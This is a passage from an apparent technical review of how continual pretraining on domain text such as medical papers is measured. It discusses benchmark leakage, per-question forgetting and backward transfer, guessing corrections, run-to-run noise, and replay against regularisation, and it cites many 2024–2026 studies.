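*M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) found that training on general instructions often helps models answer medical questions too. The chat versions of Llama 2 scored about three points higher than the base versions, although Falcon got worse. Flan-T5, a general model trained on a wide range of instructions, scored 56.5%, while PMC-LLaMA, a somewhat larger medical model, scored 53.7%. The paper concluded that the medical models appeared to have "no improved domain knowledge" compared with general ones. That conclusion is too strong, because if Flan-T5 scored higher due to practice with questions, then the scores are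 a poor measure of medical knowledge and can't show that PMC-LLaMA lacked it.

Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training questions has a much larger effect. In *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the training questions of four medical benchmarks, with and without medical pretraining first. The table shows the average accuracy and the results on two of the four.

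| Training | Average | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 38.2 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.8 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| 50 billion medical tokens, then fine-tuning | 70.8 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| The team's own pretraining method, then fine-tuning | 76.7 | 81.4 | 61.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 26.5 points, and training on 50 billion tokens of medical text added one more point. The practice questions may have taught the model some medicine as well as the format, since MedMCQA alone has more than 180,000 of them. Even so, a developer who included such questions in a medical corpus could easily attribute their effect to the medical papers. The team's own method did much better on average, but more than three quarters of its advantage over fine-tuning alone came from MedMCQA. Scores rose 21 points on MedMCQA and only 0.4 on another exam, which suggests that the model learned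 something specific to MedMCQA, perhaps its content or its style of question.

If the training data include the test questions, the model may remember the answers. PMC-LLaMA's developers had trained it on two of the M-QALM test sets. It did exceptionally well on one but not on the other, from which Subramanian and colleagues had kept only the harder items. Jeong and colleagues left three medical models out of their exam comparisons because the models' developers had trained them on questions from the same benchmarks.

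Leakage can bias a comparison in either direction. If the base model's original pretraining data included the test questions, medical training has less room to raise the score. If only the medical corpus contained them, the medical model gains an advantage unrelated to its general grasp of medicine, and comparing it with the base model won't remove that advantage. When the model later forgets those answers, it will also seem to have forgotten medicine. Doll and colleagues point out that translating the test is only a partial remedy, because a model trained on a question in English may still benefit when tested on the same question in German.

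### Scores that fall before they recover

The main finding of Guo and colleagues is that test results can depend on how far training has progressed. They trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it at intervals. Its average score on four medical benchmarks dropped during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and eventually rose above its starting level. Perplexity on Wikipedia text about medical terms fell throughout. At 5 billion tokens, the benchmark scores would have suggested that medical training was harmful, while perplexity would have suggested that it was working.

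The team calls the drop a stability gap, a term from research on image classifiers. They explain it as a balance between two parts of each training update:

G = αG_plasticity + (1 − α)G_stability.

The plasticity part fits the model to the new text, and the stability part preserves its general abilities. At first the plasticity part dominates, and the model gets worse at general tasks such as following instructions. As those abilities decline, the stability part grows and restores them. Scores on common-sense questions also fell and then recovered, which supports this account.

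The drop appeared consistently across five runs, but it probably had little to do with medical knowledge. OpenLlama began at 25.4% to 25.6% on the three benchmarks with four options, about what guessing would achieve, so those scores had little room to fall. Most of the drop must have come from PubMedQA, where the model began at 68.4%. After all 50 billion tokens, the average had risen 1.2 points, from 36.2% to 37.4%, and the three four-option scores were still between 26% and 27%.

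The team shortened the gap by repeating a smaller, more relevant set of texts and mixing in text like the original pretraining data. With 20 billion tokens, the average reached 40.7%. When they applied the same method to Llama-3-8B, its medical scores fell slightly, even though its perplexity on medical text improved greatly. After fine-tuning, that model had the best average in the Llama-3 table above. The medical pretraining therefore appeared slightly harmful or clearly helpful depending on whether the model was tested before or after fine-tuning.

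Different measures can also improve at different speeds. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen models on German medical web text and tested 18 checkpoints of each. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions and had another model judge whether each checkpoint's free-text answers were better than the original model's. Before testing, they merged each checkpoint with the original model to restore the checkpoint's ability to follow instructions.

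The judge's preference reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy took 3.5 billion. Only six models gave usable curves for both measures, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The judge's more detailed ratings may explain the difference, since helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early but factual accuracy kept improving until the end. If a developer stops training early, the model may sound expert without having learned much of the medicine.

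### Successful adaptations in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies use properly matched base models and still find gains. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) compares several selections of biomedical text by training copies of the same OLMo2-7B checkpoint on each, which isolates the effect of the text. However, the researchers deliberately chose a checkpoint from before the stage in which OLMo2's developers concentrated on knowledge, so the model probably had more left to learn than a finished one.

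Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They trained three finished models further on German medical text and compared each with its original. Average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 49.7% to 56.3% for Mistral-7B and from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

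The team also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, in which less than 1% of documents were medical.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Anatomy | Clinical knowledge | College medicine | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.1 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 50.2 | 59.1 |
| Random German text | 56.3 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 53.2 | 61.7 |
| German medical text | 62.2 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 64.9 |

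Training on random text produced 45% of the gain in the average score. The average gives 135 anatomy questions the same weight as 500 from MedQA, so the share changes when every question counts equally. Out of 1,073 questions, the original model got 616 right, the copy trained on random text 649, and the copy trained on medical text 668. Random text therefore accounts for 33 of the 52 additional correct answers, or 63%.

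The most likely explanation is that both copies became better at reading German. The medical models also improved on tests outside medicine, including mathematics and common sense, which fits this explanation. Training on medical text still produced 19 more correct answers than training on random text, mostly in anatomy and college medicine, which is the study's best evidence that the model learned some medicine. On MedQA, the licensing exam, training on random text produced slightly better results.

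The random-text copy could also serve as a control for retention, just as a copy trained on chemistry papers could for a biomedical model. If both German copies were then trained on English physics papers and each answered about 19 fewer questions correctly, the medical copy would have kept its advantage.

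## Do average scores conceal facts lost and facts gained?

A model's score on a medical test can stay the same while the questions it gets right change. For example, physics training might make a model forget which enzyme dravitol blocks, while a paper on radioactive tracers teaches it the answer to another question on the test. Its average score would stay the same, but a doctor who relied on it for information about dravitol would now get a wrong answer.

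An average score is adequate when the questions are interchangeable. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato computed backward transfer from averages over labelled pictures, and someone who wants to read handwritten digits doesn't care which sevens a model recognises. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that facts are different, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training.

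### Four outcomes for each question

Each question has one of four outcomes. The invented example below has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 600 of them correctly both before and after training.

| Before | After | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Retention | 450 |
| Right | Wrong | Forgetting | 150 |
| Wrong | Right | Backward transfer | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Non-acquisition | 250 |

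For N questions, the two measures of change are

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N,

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N.

Both are 15% here. The average changes by BT − F, which is zero, so a score table would show no forgetting at all.

The education researchers Walstad and Wagner had already proposed the same four categories in 2016 for students' answers on tests given before and after a course, as *Multiplatform software tool to disaggregate and adjust value-added learning scores* recounts. They called a change from right to wrong "negative learning".

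### The correction for guessing

Some of the 150 lost answers may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Let a be the model's accuracy and x the share of questions that it guesses correctly. A random guess is wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so

(1 − a) / (x + 1 − a) = (k − 1)/k, which gives x = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

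A model with 60% accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions gets 400 wrong and guesses about 133 (400/3) correctly, which leaves about 467 that it answers correctly without guessing.

A lucky guess counts as forgetting if the model gets the same question wrong after training. The team estimates the share of such cases by multiplying the two rates:

F_chance = x_before × (1 − a_after) = 0.133 × 0.4 = 5.3%.

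Subtracting this from the raw figure gives 15 − 5.3 = 9.7%. (The team sets any negative result to zero.) The chance part of backward transfer is the same size, so backward transfer also comes to 9.7%. On this estimate, the model has lost about 97 facts, or about a fifth of the 467 it originally knew, and gained about 97 others.

The paper's example contains an arithmetic error. Accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10%, and the paper gives the corrected figure as "about 6%". By its formula, chance accounts for (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%, so the corrected figure should be 8%. The error appears in both the first version, from October 2025, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

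The example also assumes that the model gained no correct answers. A ten-point fall in accuracy is the difference between losses and gains, so if the model gained correct answers on 5% of the questions, it must have lost them on 15%.

### Results for models adapted to code and mathematics

The team used the corrected measures to compare Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math each with the general Qwen2.5 model it was built from. The test subjects included common sense, logic, science and the liberal arts. In the table, "known before" is the team's estimate of the share of questions that the general model knew, which is the upper limit on forgetting.

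| Model | Known before (%) | Forgetting (%) | Backward transfer (%) | Share of known answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3B | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13 |
| Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13 |
| Coder 14B | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Coder 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21 |

The team calls forgetting below 10% low and between 10% and 20% moderate, so overall forgetting was low in the Coder models and moderate in the mathematics model. The mathematics model's largest loss was 20 points, on the liberal arts, where the Coder model of the same size lost 7. Backward transfer was low throughout.

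For Coder 7B, losses exceeded gains by only 1.4 points, so the average fell slightly and concealed most of the changes in both directions.

The team also concludes that larger models forget slightly less. The forgetting column doesn't show this clearly, because the figure rises from 3B to 14B before it falls. The pattern is steadier in the last column, which adjusts for larger models having more to lose.

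### Correct answers in the wrong form

The results depended heavily on the prompt. When the team used a chat prompt without solved examples, the adapted models appeared to forget much more. When asked who was president of the US, a Coder model might answer and then go on to write code. In other cases, a coding model assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed it. A program that searches the output for an option letter can miss such answers.

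Putting solved examples in the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting, and the figures in the table come from such prompts. The team also had another language model check the answers for correct ones the search program had missed. This mainly brought extreme results closer to the others and left the overall trends unchanged.

Further training often changes how a model responds. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 80 billion parameters and found marked changes in robustness and default behaviour, as well as forgotten knowledge. A question-by-question comparison can count any of these that leads to a wrong answer as forgetting.

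### What the correction leaves in

A more basic problem with the correction for guessing is that it multiplies the share of lucky guesses before training by the overall share of wrong answers afterwards. This assumes that the model is no more likely to miss the questions it once guessed than any others. But a model that didn't know an answer before training often still won't know it afterwards. If it guesses again among four options, it will be wrong 75% of the time, whereas the worked example uses 40%.

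Suppose training changes nothing and the model guesses again on every question it doesn't know. At 60% accuracy, it would have guessed correctly on 13.3% of all questions, and each new guess would have a 75% chance of being wrong, so 10% of all questions would go from right to wrong. The formula removes 5.3 points, so a model that had forgotten nothing would seem to have forgotten 4.7% of the test. The same calculation for other accuracies gives the following results, in percentages of all questions.

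| Accuracy of the unchanged model | Right to wrong by chance | Removed by the formula | Apparent forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 70 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

These figures are uncomfortably close to the 6.4% to 8.0% that the team reports for the Coder models. The formula can also underestimate forgetting. If a model makes the same guess each time, chance produces no changes, so the formula subtracts real forgetting.

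Real guesses probably fall in between, and they aren't uniform. A model may rule out two options and guess between the others, or favour a particular letter. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, developed a correction for the four student categories. Smith and White later warned that such estimates are sensitive to wrong assumptions.

### Why losses and gains often balance

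Compressing a model can change many of its answers while its accuracy stays nearly constant. Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time, which slightly alters its calculations. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that accuracy usually changed by no more than two points, although up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

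The gains keep up with the losses even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model prefers its first choice. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one form of compression changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Wrong answers that changed also became correct more often than they would have by uniform guessing.

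Continual pretraining changes a model far more than compression does, but it probably also flips answers on questions where the model's top choices are nearly tied. Many of the 150 losses and 150 gains could be questions where the choices were nearly tied both before and after training. Equal numbers of losses and gains are therefore weak evidence that a model has exchanged one set of facts for another.

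Dutta and colleagues argue that the changes still matter, because compressed models with many changed answers also did worse in open-ended conversations. But before attributing a changed answer to compression or training, a researcher needs to know how often the original model's answers change without either.

### Running the same model twice

Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model choose each token partly at random, so the same model can reason its way to a different answer on a second run. In the later version of the paper, they ran every test at least three times and reported the average and the spread. The spreads for the Coder totals are at most 0.2 points, so the estimates are repeatable. But every comparison between two checkpoints includes random changes in answers, and averaging several comparisons doesn't remove them.

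The team also tried a stricter count, using only questions on which two runs agreed before training and two runs agreed after it. Its results correlated strongly with the corrected measure, which the team takes as evidence that the measure captures robust losses. But a strong correlation is better evidence for the ranking of the models than for the size of the losses. If an unchanged model with 60% accuracy made new guesses on each run, the stricter count would still show forgetting of about 2.8%.

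A researcher could measure the random changes directly by running the earlier and later checkpoints twice each and counting the answers that change between each checkpoint's two runs. Harmon and colleagues report no such repeat-run baseline.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice and found that 1.3% of its results changed. Different hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors caused these changes, as the runs involved no deliberate randomness. At a temperature of 0.3, which adds randomness, about 20% of the results changed on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Over ten such runs, the result changed at least once for more than half of the 12,032 questions.

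A total of 20% is roughly 10% in each direction. If all the Coder 7B questions had four options, the model's forgetting before the correction was about 11%. The models and tests differ, so the similarity doesn't mean the Coder result is noise, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much of it is noise.

In the worked example, suppose two runs of the earlier checkpoint differ by 100 answers each way, as they would with fresh guesses. Training then accounts for only 50 of the 150 losses. More than 50 facts would have been forgotten, because the model would guess some of them correctly afterwards. It would also know some facts it used to guess, so fewer answers would change at random. Allowing for both effects gives about 89 facts lost and 89 gained. The original correction's estimate of 97 is close only because its errors offset each other here. It would have given 47 if no facts had been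 lost.

### Testing for a decline and testing for change

A paired significance test can show whether a fall in accuracy is more than noise. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. Suppose b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right. If the model is neither better nor worse overall, each changed question is equally likely to have gone either way. The test therefore calculates how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would give at least b heads.

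Suppose b is 180 and c is 120, so accuracy falls from 60% to 54%. A fair coin tossed 300 times would land heads at least 180 times about once in 3,000 attempts. A test that ignored that both checkpoints answered the same questions would put the probability of a drop this large at about 1 in 300. Pairing the answers helps more when fewer of them change.

Kübler and colleagues tested several compressed versions of the Llama model on 25,282 questions. In one version, 9.0% of the results changed and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a statistically significant decline (p = 0.00002). In another, 8.7% changed but accuracy stayed almost exactly the same, so the number of changed results alone would not have distinguished the two versions.

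For the same reason, McNemar's test can't answer the question that Harmon and colleagues raise. With 150 changes each way, it correctly finds no evidence of a decline in accuracy, but the model could still have forgotten 89 facts and learned 89 others.

Researchers could test for that kind of exchange by running each checkpoint several times and counting the questions that the model consistently got right before training and consistently got wrong afterwards. If training had made no difference, it wouldn't matter which runs came from which checkpoint. Researchers could therefore shuffle the "before" and "after" labels within each question thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces as many consistent losses.

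Even a consistent loss may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues caution that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that backward transfer often reflects better elicitation of knowledge the model already had. If a model answers a question about dravitol correctly in all ten runs before physics training and in none afterwards, random guessing probably doesn't explain the change. But a few solved examples in the prompt might still restore the correct answer, as they reversed many of the Coder models' apparent losses.

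## Can questions built from the training text show what was learned?

Comparing a model's answers question by question can reveal losses that an average hides, but only among the facts on the test. An exam such as MedQA may ask about very little of what is in a model's training papers. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks and training text often cover different knowledge, so a benchmark score may not reflect what the model learned.

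Let c be the share of test questions that the papers answer, u the share of those that the model couldn't already answer, and l the share of these that it learns. The score then rises by

c × u × l.

Suppose the papers answer 5% of the test questions, the model couldn't answer 60% of those before training, and it learns the answers to half of that 60%. Its score then rises by 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.5 percentage points. That is 15 questions in a test of 1,000, which is easy to miss. Later training on physics could make the model forget everything it learned from the papers, and the score would fall by the same 1.5 points.

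A score can also stay flat because u is small. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes training a small Llama model on 418 million tokens of Wikipedia before fine-tuning it to answer questions. Its accuracy was slightly lower than without the Wikipedia training, at 31.3% against 34.7% on TriviaQA and 25.3% against 26.0% on HotpotQA. The paper attributes this to the model having already memorised much of Wikipedia. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the model got about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions wrong and so still had plenty to learn.

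One remedy is to write the questions from the training text, as Mousavi and colleagues did for 100 people and places, but their method would be too slow for a corpus of research papers.

### Turning papers into unfinished sentences

In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) present a program that turns a collection of papers into a test without using annotators or a large language model. They developed it on papers about artificial intelligence, then applied it unchanged to three other fields.

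The program first searches the abstracts for phrases whose words often occur together. It then drops generic terms such as "framework" and merges near-duplicates, leaving about 300 keywords per field. One is "reinforcement learning", which means training a system through rewards.

Next, it splits the full papers into sentences and matches each sentence to keywords by similarity of meaning. It then collects the most frequent words in each keyword's sentences, leaving out any that appear with more than 80% of the keywords. For reinforcement learning, for example, this removes "learning" but keeps "policy", "rewards" and "replay" as target terms.

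Finally, the program cuts sentences off just before a target term, making 50 test items for each keyword. One sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay". (Experience replay means training a system again on its own stored experience.)

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the test records where the correct token ranks. A rank of 1 means that the correct token scored highest. If a target has several tokens, the test ranks each one given the correct tokens before it, then averages the ranks. The score for a field is the average rank after removing the highest 20% and the lowest 20%.

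Newlines and punctuation can't dominate rank as they can perplexity, and the model doesn't need to follow instructions. Rank also distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. BERT-large narrowly preferred Rome to Florence as Conti's birthplace, so Florence, the correct answer, would get a rank of about 2, whereas a right-or-wrong score would only record an error.

### Testing the rank measure

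To check the program's results, Sharma and colleagues wrote 281 unfinished sentences by hand from a textbook on deep learning. Average ranks on this expert test and on the automatic one had a correlation of 0.99, but across only six base models. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.91 to almost 1.

The correlation compares six models that differ in general ability, which is a bigger concern than the small sample because a stronger model will do better on most tests. Even perplexity, which the team rejects as a measure of domain knowledge, correlated well across base models with a reference test written by Claude Sonnet 4. A high correlation across different models is therefore weak evidence that a measure can track what one model learns and forgets.

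Comparing several copies of the same model is more useful. The team trained copies of Llama-2-7B on different fields and tested them all on artificial intelligence. Copies trained on related fields, such as computational linguistics, ranked the target terms better than copies trained on unrelated ones, such as materials science. Across these copies, scores on the automatic test correlated at 0.97 with scores on the Claude-written test, while perplexity correlated less strongly with them.

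The team also trained Llama-2-7B on 12 fields in sequence, ordered from least to most similar to artificial intelligence. The model's ranks for artificial intelligence terms got worse at first, then levelled off, and improved towards the end. Perplexity showed no clear relation to the results on the Claude-written test. In *Domain adapting LLMs*, Yıldız calls this the clearest demonstration that perplexity is the wrong tool for tracking continual learning.

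The early decline is a plausible sign of forgetting, since Llama 2 must have learned about artificial intelligence in its original pretraining. But the late improvement is weak evidence of retention, because by then the model was training on closely related papers. It could have forgotten much of what it knew and learned other things. The team also used only one training order, so similarity to the target field always rose with the amount of training.

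An appendix describes a more direct test of retention. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on text about artificial intelligence and then on text about materials science, and another copy on the materials science text alone. At the end, the first copy ranked artificial intelligence terms much better than the other copy did. It had kept some of what it learned, though this may have been general familiarity with computer science papers rather than particular facts.

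### Stock phrases and several right answers

A model can complete "Experience" with "Replay" because it has often seen the two words together. It needn't know what experience replay does, or that researchers used it to make reinforcement learning more data-efficient, which is what the sentence is about. In another item, the target is "Boltzmann" after "restricted", from "restricted Boltzmann machine", a type of neural network. Such items test vocabulary, which is part of knowing a field, but a model may remember the vocabulary even if it has forgotten the facts.

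Other items come closer to testing facts, such as a question about who proposed federated learning, with "Google" as the target. A researcher could tell the two kinds apart by deleting most of each sentence. If the model gives "Replay" the same rank after "the use of an Experience" alone as it does after the full sentence, the item is testing a stock phrase.

Many sentences also have more than one sensible ending. Sharma and colleagues reply that the targets are common terms in the field, and that a model that has learned the field gives high probability to several suitable terms, which keeps the average rank stable. This is a reasonable defence against large errors, since a target that comes after four other good answers still has a rank of 5, which is far better than 5,000.

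A small drop in the target term's rank is weaker evidence of forgetting than a large one. If physics training moves the target from rank 2 to rank 8, the model may have started to forget, or may now prefer other terms that are equally correct. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by keeping only facts with a single correct answer. The paper also checks that each fact appears in the public text used to pretrain OLMo 2.

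Removing the extreme ranks can also hide forgetting. Suppose a model ranks all 100 target terms fifth, and physics training then pushes 15 of them down to rank 10,000. The ordinary average rises from 5 to about 1,504, but the trimmed average stays at 5 because trimming removes the 20 worst ranks, which include all 15 lost terms. Sharma and colleagues also report untrimmed averages and found similar trends, but a study of retention should make the untrimmed averages its main result.

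The tests don't fully solve the coverage problem either. The test sentences came from one collection of papers and the adapted models' training text from another, so nobody established which of the tested facts the models had seen during adaptation. The program could easily take its sentences from the training papers instead, but the model might then complete them from memory of the exact wording, so the test would need paraphrases.

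### Questions from the same corpus

Zhao and colleagues developed AdaXEval, a method that produces such paraphrases. Their corpus was a set of Japanese biomedical abstracts, many with English translations. They trained llm-jp-3-13B, a bilingual model with 13 billion parameters, for four passes over half a billion tokens in one language at a time.

To build the test, they sampled 10,000 abstracts in both languages. Software picked out sentences that named at least two biomedical entities, and three language models judged whether each sentence stated a fact. GPT-4.1 then wrote a fill-in-the-blank question close to the original sentence, a reworded question, and three wrong options. After a final filter, 3,236 facts remained from the 81,770 English sentences.

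One cloze reads "Blood sugar level can be controlled by ___", and its reworded version is a question about which substance helps to manage glycemic levels. The team also tested whether a fact learned in one language was available in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

| Training and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English, close to the original wording | 36.1 | 59.6 |
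| English, reworded | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Japanese, close to the original wording | 45.7 | 75.9 |
| Japanese, reworded | 34.9 | 53.8 |

Japanese scores rose by only 3.6 points after English training, and English scores by only 3.1 after Japanese training. The Japanese gain was small because 12.7% of answers went from wrong to right while 9.2% went from right to wrong. Some of these changes were probably due to guessing.

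The large gains within each language are good evidence that the model learned more from the abstracts than their exact wording. But the training text also included generated questions and answers, so the model may have seen some of the facts in question form. The scores before training suggest that it already knew some of the facts or could guess them. The test establishes that a fact was in the corpus, but not how often the model had seen it or whether it was also in the original pretraining data.

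Zhao and colleagues also found that the model could improve on the test while becoming less likely to produce the right answers. On the cloze questions, the loss on the correct option fell early in training and then rose, but accuracy kept improving for a time because the loss on the wrong options rose faster, an effect they call loss shielding.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 3%. After more training, these fall to 1% and 0.5%. The model now chooses the right option, but it is half as likely to give that answer without seeing the options. This would count as a fact gained on a multiple-choice test, but as forgetting if measured by the loss on the right word. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they need to examine what the model writes.

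The test would suit a study of retention, although the model wasn't trained on another field afterwards. After English training, 27.1% of the cloze answers had gone from wrong to right. A researcher could then train the model on physics and track those facts, after removing any it had answered correctly only by chance.

### Why researchers invent facts

Researchers can rarely list every fact a model has seen in real text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for retention. If the new text repeats an old fact, the model can relearn it, and forgetting looks smaller than it was. Researchers studying replay also need to know which old facts the replayed text contains. They can check both when the facts are invented, which is why the experiments on lost access used biographies of fictional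 people.

The disadvantage of invented text is that it may be easier to learn from. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) provides both kinds of test, with one corpus about imaginary creatures and another of recent news. A program generates the creatures, so each question about them has an answer in one fixed form. The news corpus has extraction errors, uneven coverage and sources that occasionally contradict each other. To confirm that a test depends on its corpus, the team checks that the base model scores near chance and that training on the corpus raises its score substantially.

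The main questions in both tests cover facts with about 200 or more supporting documents, because Liu and colleagues designed the benchmark for privacy research, where a model shouldn't learn facts from a single record. The fact about dravitol appears in only one paper, so success on these questions would be weak evidence that a model could learn a fact like that.

### Following a fact from one training step to the next

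In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued the normal pretraining of partly trained versions of OLMo while inserting invented passages at known steps. One passage described the reforms of a government on Mars.

The team trained a model on a passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between repetitions. They then tested it with 1,800 unfinished sentences. Some repeated a sentence from the passage, some reworded one, and others required the model to combine information from several sentences.

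After every training step, Chang and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the answer words. It rose soon after the model trained on a passage and then began to fall. They measured forgetting as the share of the gain that remained, as O'Neill and colleagues later did for the invented metal Zorvathine. But Chang and colleagues scored only the answer, so memory of a name or writing style is less likely to be mistaken for memory of the fact.

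The share that remained fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t, the number of training steps since the last peak. Between steps t₁ and t₂, the loss was about

a × log(t₂ / t₁),

where a larger a means faster forgetting. The model therefore lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 200 and 400. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic.)

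Repeating the same words raised the probability more at first, but the advantage faded quickly. For the model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, a (higher values mean faster forgetting) was 0.25 on exact sentences after identical repetition and 0.21 after varied wording. On questions that combined sentences, the values were 0.20 and 0.15. By 1.5 trillion tokens, however, the two conditions were level on reworded sentences, and varied wording led to faster forgetting on questions that combined sentences (0.19 against 0.16).

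Slower forgetting on combined sentences doesn't necessarily mean the model remembered how to use the facts. Its initial gains were smallest on those sentences, and the straight line fitted less well. A model might also give the answer a higher probability because it had become familiar with the passage's topic.

Chang and colleagues infer that a rare fact may never accumulate enough probability for the model to produce it. If each gain disappears before the fact appears again, the model makes no lasting progress, however long training continues. They base this hypothesis on fitted lines because they didn't train models long enough to test it directly. The hypothesis matters for continual pretraining because a model that moves from biomedical papers to physics papers will rarely see the biomedical facts again.

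Forgetting in that setting may be faster than these figures suggest. Chang and colleagues kept training on OLMo's usual mixture of text, so the model didn't have to adapt to a new field. They also found that models forget faster when trained with smaller batches, and many groups that adapt models can't run batches as large as those used in pretraining.

### What replay changes

Wang and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to study why language models lose facts when training moves to new text. Their model has a single layer and a table that records how strongly each token supports each possible answer. Training adjusts the table until it reflects how often tokens and answers occur together. If the new text contains none of the old facts, the table eventually reflects only the new facts.

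Regularisation tries to prevent this by penalising changes to important weights. The training loss becomes

L_new + (k/2) × Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, ωᵢ is its importance, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a penalty slows forgetting but doesn't change where training ends up. Replay does change the end point, because the old facts remain part of what the model is trying to predict.

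The claim about regularisation depends on an assumption. Take a single weight with an old value of 0, and suppose that the loss on the new text is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. With the penalty, training ends at

θ = 1 / (1 + kω).

The penalty changes the end point if k and ω are both 1, because the weight stops halfway. If ω is 0, the weight moves all the way to 1 however large k is. Wang and colleagues argue that a model storing many facts will always have some weights that the penalty treats as unimportant but that the old facts still depend on. Their result therefore describes what is likely in large sets of facts, and doesn't apply to every penalty.

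They tested it on models that had learned about 100,000 invented people and then trained on 20,000 new ones. The table shows the percentage of the time that Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the exact answer. In the replay runs, old biographies made up a tenth of the training text.

| Training on the new people | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 83.4 | – |
| No protection | 5.1 | 65.2 |
| Weakest penalty | 4.5 | 39.7 |
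| Strongest penalty | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Replay covering all old people | 78.1 | 84.2 |
| Replay covering half of the old people | 59.7 | 82.0 |

The penalties clearly failed here, and the models also learned less about the new people. But each run ended once the model usually got the first token of the new answers right, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have performed had training continued until it converged.

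The last row suggests that replaying facts about some of the old people kept facts about others accessible, much as brief retraining did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Even if the model answered every question about the replayed half correctly, it must have scored at least 19% on the other half to average 59.7%. Without replay, it scored 5.1%.

Wang and colleagues faced the coverage problem again when they moved to real text. They trained models on a billion tokens of legal text and measured learning with the law questions in MMLU and retention with its other subjects. They did not select the law questions to match the training text. Without replay, the smaller model scored 24.4% on law and 22.5% on the other subjects, where guessing would give 25%. These scores are too low to show whether the model had lost its knowledge or only its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

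### New names for familiar things

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented knowledge more realistic in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They took 1,000 concepts from two research datasets, some concrete like dogs and others abstract like love, and looked up their properties and relations in ConceptNet, a large public database. They gave each concept an invented name, so that a model might learn that some unfamiliar creature has four legs and can run. The test sentences used wordings that the model hadn't seen in training.

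Four models learned these facts and then trained on biographies of invented people. To measure the effect, the team used the logit of the correct answer, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If s₀ is the logit at the start, s₁ after learning the concepts and s₂ after the biographies, then

learning = s₁ − s₀ and forgetting = s₁ − s₂.

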